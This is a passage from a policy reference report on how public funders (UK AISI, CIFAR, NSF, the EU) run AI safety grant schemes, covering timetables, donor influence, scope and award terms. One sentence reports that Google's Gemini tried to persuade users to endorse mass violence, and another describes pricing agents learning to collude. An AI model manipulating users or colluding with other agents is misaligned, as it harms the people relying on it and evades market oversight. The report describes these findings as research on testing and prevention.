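Other arrangements have had planned timetables about as short. The table compares the Challenge Fund with the systemic grants, the Alignment Project and a government-funded Canadian scheme run by CIFAR, a research charity. The dates for the last two come from the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* and CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025).

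| Fund | Who runs it | Applications closed | Planned decision | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenge Fund** | AISI | No single date | Within four weeks of full application | 8 to 10 |
| **Systemic AI Safety Grants** | AISI with UKRI's peer review | 26 November 2024 | In time for a start on 5 February 2025 | 10 |
| **Alignment Project** | AISI with a coalition of funders | 10 September 2025 | 5 to 19 November 2025 | 8 to 10 |
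| **Catalyst Projects** | CIFAR | 14 November 2025 | January 2026 | 7 to 11 |

Outside peer review therefore added almost no time to the UK's planned timetable. Actual decisions may have taken longer. AISI named the Alignment Project's winners in February 2026, three months after the planned decision, and CIFAR named its own in late March, although the teams may have heard earlier. A fast timetable can also make the review worse. After applications closed, UKRI planned to produce a shortlist by mid-December 2024, which left reviewers about three weeks to assess more than 300 applications.

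An institute that decides alone can also end up judging proposals that its own staff helped to write. The Alignment Project partly addresses this by requiring the final panel to be independent of the staff member who worked on the proposal, but this does not make the panel independent of AISI.

Such an institute can change its plans quickly, which is useful in a fast-moving field but hard on applicants. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute expected to reopen applications to the Alignment Project that summer. By August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, so a team that had prepared a proposal that spring would have been unable to submit it.

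Projects funded directly by a government department may also have shorter deadlines. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI pays for directly, but 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. This is probably because the government's financial year ends in March. Using an outside body does not entirely remove this pressure. CIFAR's projects, for example, had to start before 31 March, when Canada's financial year ends. Six months may be enough for a mathematics project, but a team studying a hospital could spend most of that time getting permission to begin.

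### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, divides its research between two bodies, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Projects that researchers propose go through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The National Research Council, a government research body, carries out projects on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity. The institute itself is an office in the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED).

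*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR's share is C$27 million. That is 54% of the original budget, and CIFAR receives it under a contribution agreement. According to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0*, such agreements are also the main way Canada delivers its wider AI strategy. CIFAR asks for proposals in the safety institute's priority areas but accepts other topics. The programme's advisory research council assesses the proposals with outside experts.

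This protects researchers from a minister's wishes better than the British split does, since apparently no official has to approve each project. But Canada's AI research community is small. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* describes the first research council, which had two co-directors and nine other members. The nine came from the National Research Council, the University of British Columbia and Canada's national AI institutes (the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton). CIFAR had always planned to draw its advisers largely from these bodies. The National Research Council's place gives the government a say.

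Half of the eight projects that CIFAR announced in March 2026 include someone from one of the same institutions. These institutions employ many of the country's AI experts, so the overlap is not evidence of favouritism. But a council member should not mark a colleague's proposal, and CIFAR's call for proposals contains no rule about this. CIFAR may well have one elsewhere, and there would be no harm in printing it in the call.

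In 2025 CIFAR spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects. Two networks received C$700,000 each, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. One works on AI's bias against dialects and the other on protecting courts from synthetic content. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR added four Canadian projects under the Alignment Project in February 2026, with C$165,000 each for a year. The eight projects of March 2026 share over C$1 million. These awards total about C$4.4 million, or a sixth of CIFAR's C$27 million, including the whole C$1 million that Canada pledged to the Alignment Project.

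*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the eight March projects, which vary in how much they concern AI in use. Four test how people respond to AI. One of these follows voters through repeated conversations with a chatbot, because most earlier work tested a single conversation. Another examines when a chatbot's show of empathy starts to make medical decisions worse. Two more projects design institutions around AI, such as certification for AI in professional roles. The remaining two mainly aim to change the models.

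Most of the eight projects study AI's surroundings, but largely through the researchers' own experiments. None of the descriptions mentions records from a hospital or company that already uses AI. The size of the awards may be one reason, since C$70,000 a year pays for little more than one junior researcher. The four alignment projects are mostly about models, although one studies whether further training can reliably correct a system that goes wrong after release.

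The Canadian programme was growing by late 2026. Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* reports that the federal strategy of June 2026 included a plan to invest C$50 million in the safety institute to monitor emerging risks and advance research. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) treats the commitment as a boost, which suggests new money, but it is unclear whether the sum adds to the 2024 budget, which was also C$50 million.

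On 3 December 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced in a speech another C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence, almost as much as CIFAR had spent on research projects in 2025. According to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), this came days after an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Ministers can react to an attack within a week, which is too soon for a programme that waits for researchers' proposals, but a fund that only reacted to attacks would never prepare for anything else.

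### The United States

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, comes closest to the research council acting independently. With NIST, the federal standards agency, it gave $20 million to the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a consortium of four universities led by the University of Maryland. TRAILS awards small grants of its own. In the fourth round, from August 2026, five projects received between $40,000 and $160,000 each, just over $515,000 in total (Ventsias, 2026), or about 2.6% of the federal award.

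Two of the projects clearly draw on experience with AI in use. David Broniatowski of George Washington University and Valerie Reyna of Cornell are using reports from the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI went wrong, to find out why people react differently to the same failure. Another team is studying how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., turn broad principles about AI into everyday practice, and will write guidance for other cities and counties.

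A third project analyses the language people use to express trust in AI in surveys. A fourth is developing a four-course certificate for public health workers, which students are helping to design. The last project is closer to model safety. Two engineers are building lightweight AI for drones and testing it against simulated hazards such as changing light and unexpected obstacles.

Trust is the common theme, but a trusted system is not necessarily safe. The incident project will test whether explanations that suit people's values rebuild trust better than technical detail does. Restoring trust could do harm if the system is still faulty. The project may well address this risk, since it also looks at responsibility and accountability.

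The NSF and NIST had to choose only one consortium, TRAILS, which can then award small grants without a national competition. Such a competition would cost too much for a grant of $40,000. But all five teams came from four universities, so a researcher elsewhere probably had no chance, even with much better access to a hospital. TRAILS intends the grants to help its teams win larger sums from outside, so the main measure of success is whether other funders support the projects.

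The $20 million is large by the standards of American AI safety spending. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts the budget of AISI's US equivalent at $10 million a year. The US government has also turned to testing models before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to evaluate the cyber capabilities of frontier models, with developers giving the agencies up to 30 days of early access, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

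### The European Union

The European Commission both funds research and regulates AI. Horizon Europe, its research programme, awards grants through open competitions that outside experts judge. The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and relies on outside specialists for some of the testing. Its need is more immediate, because its enforcement powers over these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A contract suits this testing better than a research grant, because the office can set the question and the deadline.

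Private donors pay for some of the work. In the first half of 2026 Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two non-profits that were developing tests for the AI Office to check whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused a direct request to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own tests, and Gemini's compliance rate on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points.

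This post-deployment research changed a model, but it has little to do with how a school or a court should protect itself. The EU's example therefore does not meet the need that the UK's systemic grants address.

Founders Pledge raises money for such grants, so it has a reason to stress how little capacity the AI Office has. But if its account is right, the office depends on charity for part of its evidence. A company facing a fine would ask who had paid for the tests, and the office would be in a stronger position if it had paid for them itself.

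### Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, backs the Alignment Project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Its contribution therefore pays more for research on models than for research on the places that use them. The institutes of Singapore, Japan and South Korea are not on the AI Security Institute's list of backers, but the list doesn't show what they fund at home.

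Joining a foreign fund lets a small institute get expert review cheaply, without building its own system. This works well for alignment research, but a study of British hospitals would be less useful to an Australian health minister because hospital staffing, software and law differ between the two countries.

### Where the last word belongs

For research on AI in use, the best arrangement is probably the British one, changed so that the research council makes the awards. AISI would still set the subject, since it knows what government needs, and its staff would still follow the projects. It could veto a project on security grounds or because another team was already doing the work, and would publish the number of vetoes and the reasons. AISI would lose some control over the balance of subjects, but could recover it by setting each subject's share of the budget before anyone applies.

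If the work is urgent or secret, however, the body that needs the answer, such as a regulator with a test due by August, should commission it and decide alone.

### Company money in public funds

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promises that its funding does not create a new selection process, "nor influence the existing process". The fund's rules allow funders more influence than that. The AI Security Institute told applicants that each funder "in the consortium may review and score applications" and may use its own criteria.

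OpenAI's promise can still be true. AISI planned to choose the projects by 19 November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its gift. If AISI kept to that timetable, the gift came too late to affect the scores.

But the AI Security Institute announced the winners and the new money together, so someone had to choose which extra projects to fund. It had received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. At the average award of £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. The further £12 million would pay for about 27 of the remaining 68, and OpenAI's share would cover about 12.

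OpenAI describes the extra projects as already vetted, but many of the 68 might fit that description. OpenAI had no influence on the choice if AISI went down a ranked list until the money ran out, but it had a great deal of influence if it could pick its 12 from the list.

A backer can choose which research its money supports. Canada, for example, offered up to C$1 million specifically for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). Canada was open about this restriction, and a government has good reasons to spend at home. But a company with the same freedom might favour research that helps its own products, or avoid a project likely to show that its methods fail.

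Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers in August 2025, while applications were open, so neither can argue that it joined too late to score proposals. The rules allowed both companies to do so, whether or not they did.

AISI also depends on some of these companies for access to new models. It tests the models under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains, and a developer can withhold a model. Anthropic was restricting its Mythos 5.1 model to organisations inside the US, according to a letter that AISI published in September 2026. AISI would find it awkward to fund research that might embarrass a company whose models it needs to test, and taking the company's money would make this worse. A research council does not need access to unreleased models, so it is a safer recipient of corporate donations.

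Contributions in kind raise a further problem. In October 2026 the UK government committed £100 million to the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic will each provide £100 million in credits for using their models, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the credits as "up to" 200 million in total. At face value, the companies' credits could be worth twice the government's contribution.

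A credit probably costs the company less than its face value, and the lab can spend it only on that company's services. Scientists who build their methods around two companies' models may find it hard to switch later, even if a rival's model is safer. Reid sees the lab as part of a wider strategy to set up institutions outside existing departments. If so, the boards of these institutions will have to deal with such conflicts, and Parliament will find the boards harder to question than a minister.

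### Making OpenAI's promise checkable

A public fund can take company money and still choose fairly, but a promise from the donor is not enough. These safeguards would let an outsider check it:

- **Publish every contribution, with its date and conditions.** The UK government announced OpenAI's £5.6 million but grouped the rest as "support from Microsoft and others". The list should include computing credits and any right to choose projects.
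- **Fix the ranking before discussing the money.** The fund would lodge its ranked list with an auditor, pay for projects in order and explain any exceptions. The names of unsuccessful applicants could stay confidential.
- **Keep companies out of the scoring, or measure what their scores change.** Suppose a company scores all 101 shortlisted proposals and the fund supports the top 60. An auditor removes the company's scores, ranks the proposals again and finds 57 of the same projects in the top 60. The company's scores then changed three awards.
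- **Separate the staff and declare their interests.** The people who negotiate access to a company's models should not choose projects that the company pays for. Advisers should declare their ties too. The AI Security Institute's seven listed advisers include a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, whose name it marked as still to be confirmed.
- **Give donors no control over results.** The agreement should rule out a veto on publication and stop a company from withdrawing money or credits after an unwelcome finding.

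An auditor with the dated ranking and the list of awards could settle the question about OpenAI's 12 projects in an afternoon. Donors' influence over a fund's research priorities is harder to detect. OpenAI cannot have shaped the first round's priorities as a donor, because AISI published them before the company joined. If there is a second round, OpenAI will already be a backer when AISI drafts the priorities, so AISI should publish any comments donors make on the draft.

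## Writing the scope of a call

A funder sets out its priorities in a scope statement, the part of a call for proposals that defines which projects the funder will consider. A vague scope statement wastes researchers' time. A call for "research on AI safety in healthcare" could attract one team that wants to train a better diagnostic model, another that wants to observe nurses using the current one, and a third that wants to plan for hospitals without doctors in 2050. If the funder only wants the second project, the scope statement should make that clear so that the other two teams don't spend a month writing proposals.

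The statement has to settle the object of study, the time horizon, the sectors and the exclusions. Naming the ward instead of the model as the object of study rules out the team with the diagnostic model. A five-year horizon rules out the planners for 2050. The list of sectors determines whether a court or a port may also take part. Exclusions deal with whatever remains unclear, and they work best when applicants can check them without help. In its guidance for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA, the UK government's agency for high-risk research, excluded running the software on edge devices (small computers at the place of use, such as inside a camera) from one part of the programme, which engineers could easily check against their own proposals.

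### The scope of the Systemic AI Safety Grants

The AI Safety Institute called the scope of its systemic grants "deliberately broad". A project could study how a societal system is vulnerable to frontier AI, produce data needed to address the problem, or propose and test a way to make the system more resilient. The main exclusion was work focused on the model itself.

Teams could still build AI under this exclusion. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) examples for applicants include AI tools for screening synthetic DNA orders and for detecting cyber-attacks. AISI apparently meant to exclude attempts to make existing models safer but welcome projects that use AI as a defence.

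The horizon was two to five years. Over that period, AISI expected more of the economy to adopt AI, and it expected models to act on users' behalf, produce better audio and video, adapt to users' tastes and beliefs, and interact with each other more often. It was "less interested" in capabilities that might take much longer, but did not exclude them. Counting from October 2024, the range began in October 2026. A 12-month project that started on schedule in February 2025 would have finished eight months before then, leaving some time to act on the findings. Applicants could also study harms that were already occurring.

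AISI suggested five areas that cut across sectors:

- **Monitoring:** tracking where society uses AI, and passing information from the people who notice a risk to those who can address it.
- **Markets for risk:** helping insurers price both continuing harms to particular communities and rare but enormous catastrophes.
- **Infrastructure for AI agents:** making agents identifiable and their actions traceable.
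- **Governance tools:** giving authorities technical and institutional means to respond, such as algorithms that act as circuit breakers.
- **Over- and under-reliance:** finding out where people and companies depend on AI too much or too little.

It also listed ten sectors, with suggestions for each.

| Sector | One suggestion |
|---|---|
| Democracy and media | Measure trust in democratic processes as AI-generated content spreads |
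| Education | Build a system for gathering evidence on frontier AI in education |
| Economy and labour market | Use AI to help workers retrain |
| Health, biosafety and biosecurity | Identify pathogens early |
| Finance and insurance | Simulate failures of AI tools and monitor markets in real time |
| Legal | Help judges assess evidence that AI may have generated |
| Emergency services | Train staff to spot failures before they occur |
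| Transport | Look for biases that affect access to services |
| Food, water and energy | Monitor the risks of more centralised control |
| Communications and IT | Give defenders better automated tools than attackers have |

Applicants could propose problems outside both lists.

### What a project on agent infrastructure would do

Suppose patients use AI agents to book and cancel hospital appointments, and one morning 400 bookings disappear. The hospital needs to know whether the patients changed their minds or an agent malfunctioned.

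*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), which AISI cited to applicants, assesses three measures that would help. An agent identifier shows whether an agent took part in an interaction, and which one. It extends the idea of a watermark, which marks only text, images or audio, to everything the agent does with outside tools and services, including a cancellation. Real-time monitoring could let someone stop the agent after 20 cancellations instead of 400. An activity log would let the hospital reconstruct what happened that morning, including any exchanges between agents and any delayed effects.

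A research team could build a copy of the booking system, send in agents with known faults and compare three levels of logging. The lightest log would record only the time and the agent's identifier. The middle log would add each action, and the fullest would also include the patient's conversation with the agent, which could easily reveal an illness. Chan and colleagues discuss how such measures vary in intrusiveness and informativeness. If staff traced 45 of 50 faults with the middle log and 48 with the fullest, the hospital might decide that tracing three more faults did not justify reading patients' conversations.

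Test agents also avoid using real patients' data, an approach to privacy that *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes in earlier research. But an attacker's agent will not carry an identifier as the test agents do, so the team would also have to test how the booking system handles unlabelled agents. Visibility into agents was still limited after AISI's call closed, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025).

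### What a project on reliance would do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes systemic over-reliance as many users or infrastructure companies depending too heavily on AI. They may act on incorrect outputs, or be unprepared when the system suddenly becomes unavailable. AISI's sample problem statement, on legal and medical advice, falls in this area.

A more accurate model does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that staff act on. Suppose a tool misreads 100 of 1,000 scans. Staff check its work carefully and catch half of the errors, so they act on 50. The next version misreads only 60, but staff have come to trust it and catch just one error in ten, so they act on 54. A test of the model alone would show a large improvement, so a research team has to observe the staff as well.

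Outages show why the problem can be systemic. Suppose ten hospitals use ten different suppliers, and each supplier's service fails independently on one day in 100. An average of 0.1 hospitals lose their tool each day. If all ten switch to a single supplier with the same failure rate, the average stays the same, but all ten lose the tool together on one day in 100. With separate suppliers, the chance of that on a given day is one in 10²⁰. A hospital that loses its tool can send patients to neighbours whose tools still work, but it can't do this when a shared supplier fails.

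A project could map which hospitals share a supplier, then switch the AI tool off for a planned afternoon and time how long staff working by hand take to return to normal speed. AISI wanted to know how much reliance is acceptable, given how critical the task is and how easily an organisation could switch to another model. The drill would give a hospital part of the answer and a tested contingency plan.

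Under-reliance matters too, because staff who overrule a good tool also harm patients. A study that counted only the errors staff accepted would favour the ward where staff trusted the tool least.

### Broad and narrow calls

A broad call is useful when the funder does not yet know what to ask. AISI wanted to crowdsource problems as well as solutions, and had some success. It funded one project on AI in smart wearables and another on models that work out where a photograph was taken. Neither subject was among the examples in its call, so a call limited to those examples would probably have missed both.

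When each team studies a different question, the results are hard to combine or compare. Suppose instead that 20 teams each observe 100 clinicians and measure how many accept a wrong suggestion from an AI tool. If the true share is about half, each team's estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Pooling all 2,000 clinicians cuts it to about two, provided the hospitals are alike. If the hospitals differ, comparing the 20 results may show which ones cope better, which would also be useful.

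A narrow call makes sense once the funder knows what it needs. ARIA planned 10 to 16 awards in a single technical area, with up to £3.5 million in the first year, or roughly £220,000 to £350,000 each. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* limits the lab's initial work to detecting biological threats early and speeding up vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. That scope excludes a hospital's problem with a diagnostic chatbot, even a serious one.

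A call can also be narrow in subject and broad in method. CRANE's *Call for Proposals* (2026) required applicants to put cyber security at the centre of their research and explain the threat, vulnerability, assurance challenge or resilience problem they would address. They could propose a pilot, a feasibility study or policy research, and speculative ideas were welcome. This seems a good model for a second round on AI in use, which could focus on hospital outages, for example, instead of cyber security.

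### Societal resilience in the Challenge Fund

AISI's next scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund of March 2025, covered research on both society and models. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities. Three concern AI systems themselves: safeguards against misuse, protocols for keeping AI under control, and the alignment of AI's goals with human intentions. The fourth is societal resilience, which means making the systems and infrastructure around AI more resilient.

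If AISI had divided the money equally, societal resilience would have received £1.25 million, enough for six grants at the maximum of £200,000. But AISI did not announce how much each area would get. A study of hospital outages therefore had to compete with a new method for controlling AI agents, and reviewers had no obvious way to compare the two. The emphasis had also shifted to national security, which the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* put first, although it named healthcare, finance and energy among the places where AI could fail.

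The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* explains that AISI revised the priorities three months after the launch to match its own research agenda more closely. Later applicants got a clearer idea of what AISI wanted, but over a hundred teams had already applied under the old priorities. A fund that follows its staff's agenda is also less likely to discover problems they have overlooked. AISI left room for such problems by still accepting topics outside the priorities.

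### Sorting the 20 funded projects

A scope statement is only a statement of intent, so it is worth comparing with the awards. AISI has published seven themes for its 20 systemic grants but no classification by object of study. The one below is this reference's own, based on the titles and descriptions that the AI Security Institute and some of the universities have published. It uses these criteria:

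- **Setting:** the project studies or changes how particular people, organisations or sectors use AI or withstand its effects.
- **Infrastructure:** the project builds technical systems or procedures around models that could serve many settings.
- **Behaviour:** the project studies or changes what models or agents do.

A project that fits two groups belongs in the one that matches its main object of study, even if its title names a sector. A question mark means that the published information could also support placing the project in another group.

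| Project, with some titles shortened | Organisations | Group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Alan Turing Institute | Setting |
| Guiding the boots on the ground: safety of AI in the public sector | Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin | Setting |
| Evolving Human-AI Competencies: workforce development | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Setting |
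| Work for AI Safety (WAIS) | Queen Mary University of London | Setting |
| CLIO: oversight of language models in clinics | Newtons Tree | Setting |
| Agentic AI in judicial decision-making | Ulster | Setting |
| SAFEHAZ: AI in high-hazard environments | Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | Setting |
| WearAI: AI in smart wearables | Glasgow, Edinburgh | Setting |
| AEGIS: AI-enabled guide for investment strategies | Edinburgh | Setting? |
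| BRA(AI)N: resilience and accountability in AI navigation | East Anglia, Sussex | Setting? |
| AI-generated synthetic data in autonomous vehicle development | Coventry | Setting? |
| Learning infrastructure for AI safety incidents | Nottingham | Infrastructure |
| C3Infer: confidential and certified running of AI models | Imperial College London | Infrastructure |
| Trustworthy AI agents for information veracity | Oxford, McGill, Mila | Infrastructure? |
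| AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model | Oxford | Behaviour |
| AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Edinburgh | Behaviour |
| Cooperative behaviour of systems of generative agents | King's College London | Behaviour |
| Safety of operating systems AI agents | Oxford | Behaviour? |
| PRIV-LOC: privacy risks of models that locate images | Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology | Behaviour? |
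| Decision-making and cooperation among AI agents in telecoms | Leeds | Behaviour? |

That puts 11 projects in settings, three in infrastructure and six in behaviour, but the seven marked with question marks could change these totals. AISI describes the work on locating images as developing "sociotechnical solutions", and it files the operating-system and telecoms projects under securing infrastructure. Moving those three would leave three projects under behaviour. Other projects might belong under behaviour instead. The investment guide may mostly be a new AI tool, and the Coventry project may mostly concern how synthetic data affects the vehicle's own model. If all seven doubtful projects belong under behaviour, it has ten. So at least half of the portfolio concerns more than the model itself, which is broadly what AISI had asked for.

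Sector coverage is patchier. No title names education, emergency services, food, water or energy, although AISI lists education among the fields its projects cover and a high-hazard site could well be an energy plant. No title mentions insurance or markets for risk either. Six titles mention agents or agentic AI, and the Edinburgh, King's and Leeds teams all study how agents cooperate or compete. AISI could have asked those three teams to run one shared test without narrowing the call for anyone else.

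### Two borderline projects

The Oxford project on hard choices, led by the legal philosopher Ruth Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes, starts from Chang's view that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with her, gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would settle the choice, but for most people it would not. The University of Oxford's *The Parity Model* argues that simple rankings are poorly suited to such decisions, such as choosing between two job candidates with different qualifications.

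Changing how an AI system compares options is work on the model, which the call excluded. Chang connects this work to alignment, warning that on the current path "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment". But the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes the aim as supporting people who make high-stakes decisions. If a recruitment system recognised that two candidates were on a par and passed the choice to an interview panel, a study of what the panel did next would be within scope. The published descriptions do not show how much of the grant pays for each kind of work.

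The Edinburgh project on games has a stronger claim. Its researchers want to see how agents might come to collude without any designer intending it, and AISI had invited experiments on AI collusion. Two pricing agents can each seem harmless when their developers test them separately, then learn through interacting that undercutting a rival is never profitable. However, a game has no customers and no regulator, and the project, according to its title, also aims to improve the agents' behaviour. It would fit the call best if it identified warning signs that a regulator could look for in a real market.

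After making the awards, the AI Security Institute said the programme's objectives included methods that ensure AI systems "operate safely and predictably at scale". That description fits both projects better than the original call did. This is a little unfair to any researcher who did not apply because the call excluded model-focused work.

### A test for doubtful proposals

Reviewers need a quick way to apply the scope. In UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), an appeal for reviewers, the estimate was about three hours' work each for the first sift. Spread over 300 applications, three hours from each of 150 people comes to 90 minutes per application, or half an hour each if three people read it. The scope check should take two or three of those minutes. For a call on AI in use with a five-year horizon, three questions would do:

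1. Who outside the developer would act differently if the project succeeded?
2. Would the result still be useful if nobody changed the model?
3. Does the project concern AI that organisations use now or could plausibly use within five years?

A proposal is in scope if it answers the first question by naming somebody and the answers to the other two are yes. If only part of a project is in scope, the funder can offer to pay for that part.

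A proposal to retrain a hospital chatbot to make fewer mistakes about drug doses fails the first two questions, even though the chatbot is used in a hospital. The nurses would carry on as before, and the whole benefit would come from changing the model. The work may well be valuable, but it belongs in a fund for model safety.

A second team wants to simulate competition between pricing agents for rival petrol stations and find price patterns that suggest collusion. The proposal passes because a competition regulator could search real prices for the same patterns without altering any agents, and petrol stations could easily adopt such agents within five years. It would fail the second question if the team planned only to train agents that don't collude.

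The third proposal would work out how engineers could regain control of an electricity grid that AI has run without any staff for a decade. The grid's operators would use the answer and would not need a different model, but the situation could not arise within five years, even if the last engineer left tomorrow. The funder should reject the proposal and invite the team to propose a drill for losing the AI tools that control rooms already use.

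## Setting the terms of the award and selecting projects

With £4 million to spend, a funder can make 40 awards of £100,000, 20 of £200,000 or 10 of £400,000. More awards mean more ideas tested, but a grant too small for its question may be wasted. A team with £100,000 might observe nurses in one hospital but be unable to tell whether their habits were peculiar to that hospital. AISI capped its systemic grants at £200,000 and later used the same cap for its Challenge Fund. The two programmes had quite different conditions, which affected who could apply.

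### The terms of the two grants

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| **Award** | Up to £200,000, for 12 months | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| **Who can lead** | An employee of an eligible UK university, public body, charity or company | A researcher at an eligible university or non-profit organisation in any country |
| **Money for partners abroad** | Up to 30% of the cost of the grant | The leader can be abroad |
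| **Payment** | UKRI pays the lead organisation on its standard terms | Monthly in arrears, after reports on milestones |

A British company that sells software to hospitals could lead a systemic grant but not a Challenge Fund project. A Canadian university could lead a Challenge Fund project but could join a systemic grant only as a partner. Letting companies lead makes sense for research on AI in use, because some of them run the systems that researchers want to study. Requiring a British leader makes less sense if the best records of a failure are in Toronto. Neither scheme accepted researchers without a host organisation.

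The 30% limit still allowed up to £60,000 of a full-size systemic grant to go to partners abroad. UKRI paid the British organisation, which had to check its foreign partner's eligibility, draw up an agreement and pass on the money. Small charities usually lack the office that a large university has for this work. Two of the 20 winning teams include overseas organisations, one with partners in Canada and the other with a partner in Australia.

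The terms were hardest on the organisations that let researchers in. The AI Safety Institute expected a "project partner" to contribute money or help in kind and to claim back only minor costs such as travel. Suppose a hospital gives 200 hours of nurses' time, at £30 an hour, to a drill in which staff work without their AI tool. As a project partner, the hospital would bear the full £6,000. If the team made it a subcontractor instead, the grant would normally cover 80% of the cost, or £4,800. But a hospital manager who read only the definition of a project partner might reasonably have declined to take part.

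Winners of systemic grants own whatever they invent but must release any software under an open-source licence. A university gives up little by doing this, but a company that hopes to sell the software may well decide not to take part. Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics accepted the rule, but their project with King's College London is about training workers and may not produce much software.

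It is less clear how senior the leader of a systemic grant had to be. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) invited researchers "at every career stage". But according to Funds for Individuals, a website that lists grants, an academic leader under the same call had to be a lecturer or equivalent, and most holders of postdoctoral fellowships could not apply. AISI did not repeat that rule in its answers to applicants, but referred them to EPSRC's general conditions, which may be its source. If the rule applied, a junior researcher who had spent two years on the wards would have needed a senior colleague to lead the project.

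The main obstacle to taking part in the Challenge Fund was cash flow. The AI Security Institute (AISI) originally planned to pay winners at the end of the project, with part-payments along the way in some cases, according to the fund's original notice on the government's grants website. Three months after the launch, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears, mainly to help smaller organisations. If AISI paid only at the end, a charity with a nine-month project costing £20,000 a month would have to cover the whole £180,000 itself until then. With monthly payments, and a month for AISI to check each report, it would need about £40,000. In exceptional cases, AISI will also consider one advance payment.

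The monthly payments depend on milestones, which are harder to meet in research on AI in use than in laboratory work. A team testing a model can promise 500 results by the end of March, while a team waiting for a hospital's permission can promise very little by then. If AISI withholds the payment, the team's employer still has to pay its staff. The early milestones of such a project should be steps the team controls, such as submitting the request for permission.

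A careless advertisement can also put off the people a fund wants. The Challenge Fund's notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, marked the fund as suitable for small and medium-sized enterprises but not for voluntary, community and social enterprises. But AISI's rules admitted non-profit organisations and excluded ordinary companies.

### What £200,000 buys

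UK research councils usually pay universities 80% of a project's full economic cost, which includes a share of the buildings, the finance office and other overheads. The university covers the remaining 20%. A cap of £200,000 could therefore apply to the award, which would allow a project costing up to £250,000, or to the full cost, which would limit the award to £160,000.

AISI's guidance for the systemic grants asked applicants for an approximate budget "up to the budget limit, £200K", which could refer to the grant or to the whole project. An applicant to an earlier competition raised a similar question in UKRI's *Artificial intelligence innovation to accelerate health research webinar QA* (2023), asking whether a maximum of £750,000 meant that UKRI would contribute £600,000 or the full £750,000.

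The cap on the systemic grants most likely applied to the award rather than to the full cost of the project. The UK government announced "up to £200,000 in grants", and C2D3's *Seed grant*, a notice from a data research centre at the University of Cambridge, also gives the grant size as £200,000. The programme's budget fits this reading, because 20 awards of £200,000 come to exactly £4 million. If the cap had applied to the full cost, 20 university projects would have used at most £3.2 million. This is still an inference, because the guidance does not specify which amount the cap applied to.

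The difference matters a lot to a small project. The budget below uses invented but plausible monthly costs, including overheads, of £9,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and £15,000 for a full-time professor. The professor leads the project for one day a week.

| | Cap on the award | Cap on the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Full economic cost** | £250,000 | £200,000 |
| **Grant, at 80%** | £200,000 | £160,000 |
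| **University's contribution** | £50,000 | £40,000 |
| **Professor, one day a week for 12 months** | £36,000 | £36,000 |
| **Travel, equipment and transcription** | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| **Left for researchers** | £189,000 | £139,000 |
| **Researcher-months at £9,000 each** | 21 | 15 |

On the more likely reading of the cap, the largest systemic grant pays for 21 months of a researcher's time, which is somewhat less than two people working for a year. That is enough for a careful study of one or two hospitals. If the cap applied to the full cost, the grant would pay for almost six months less.

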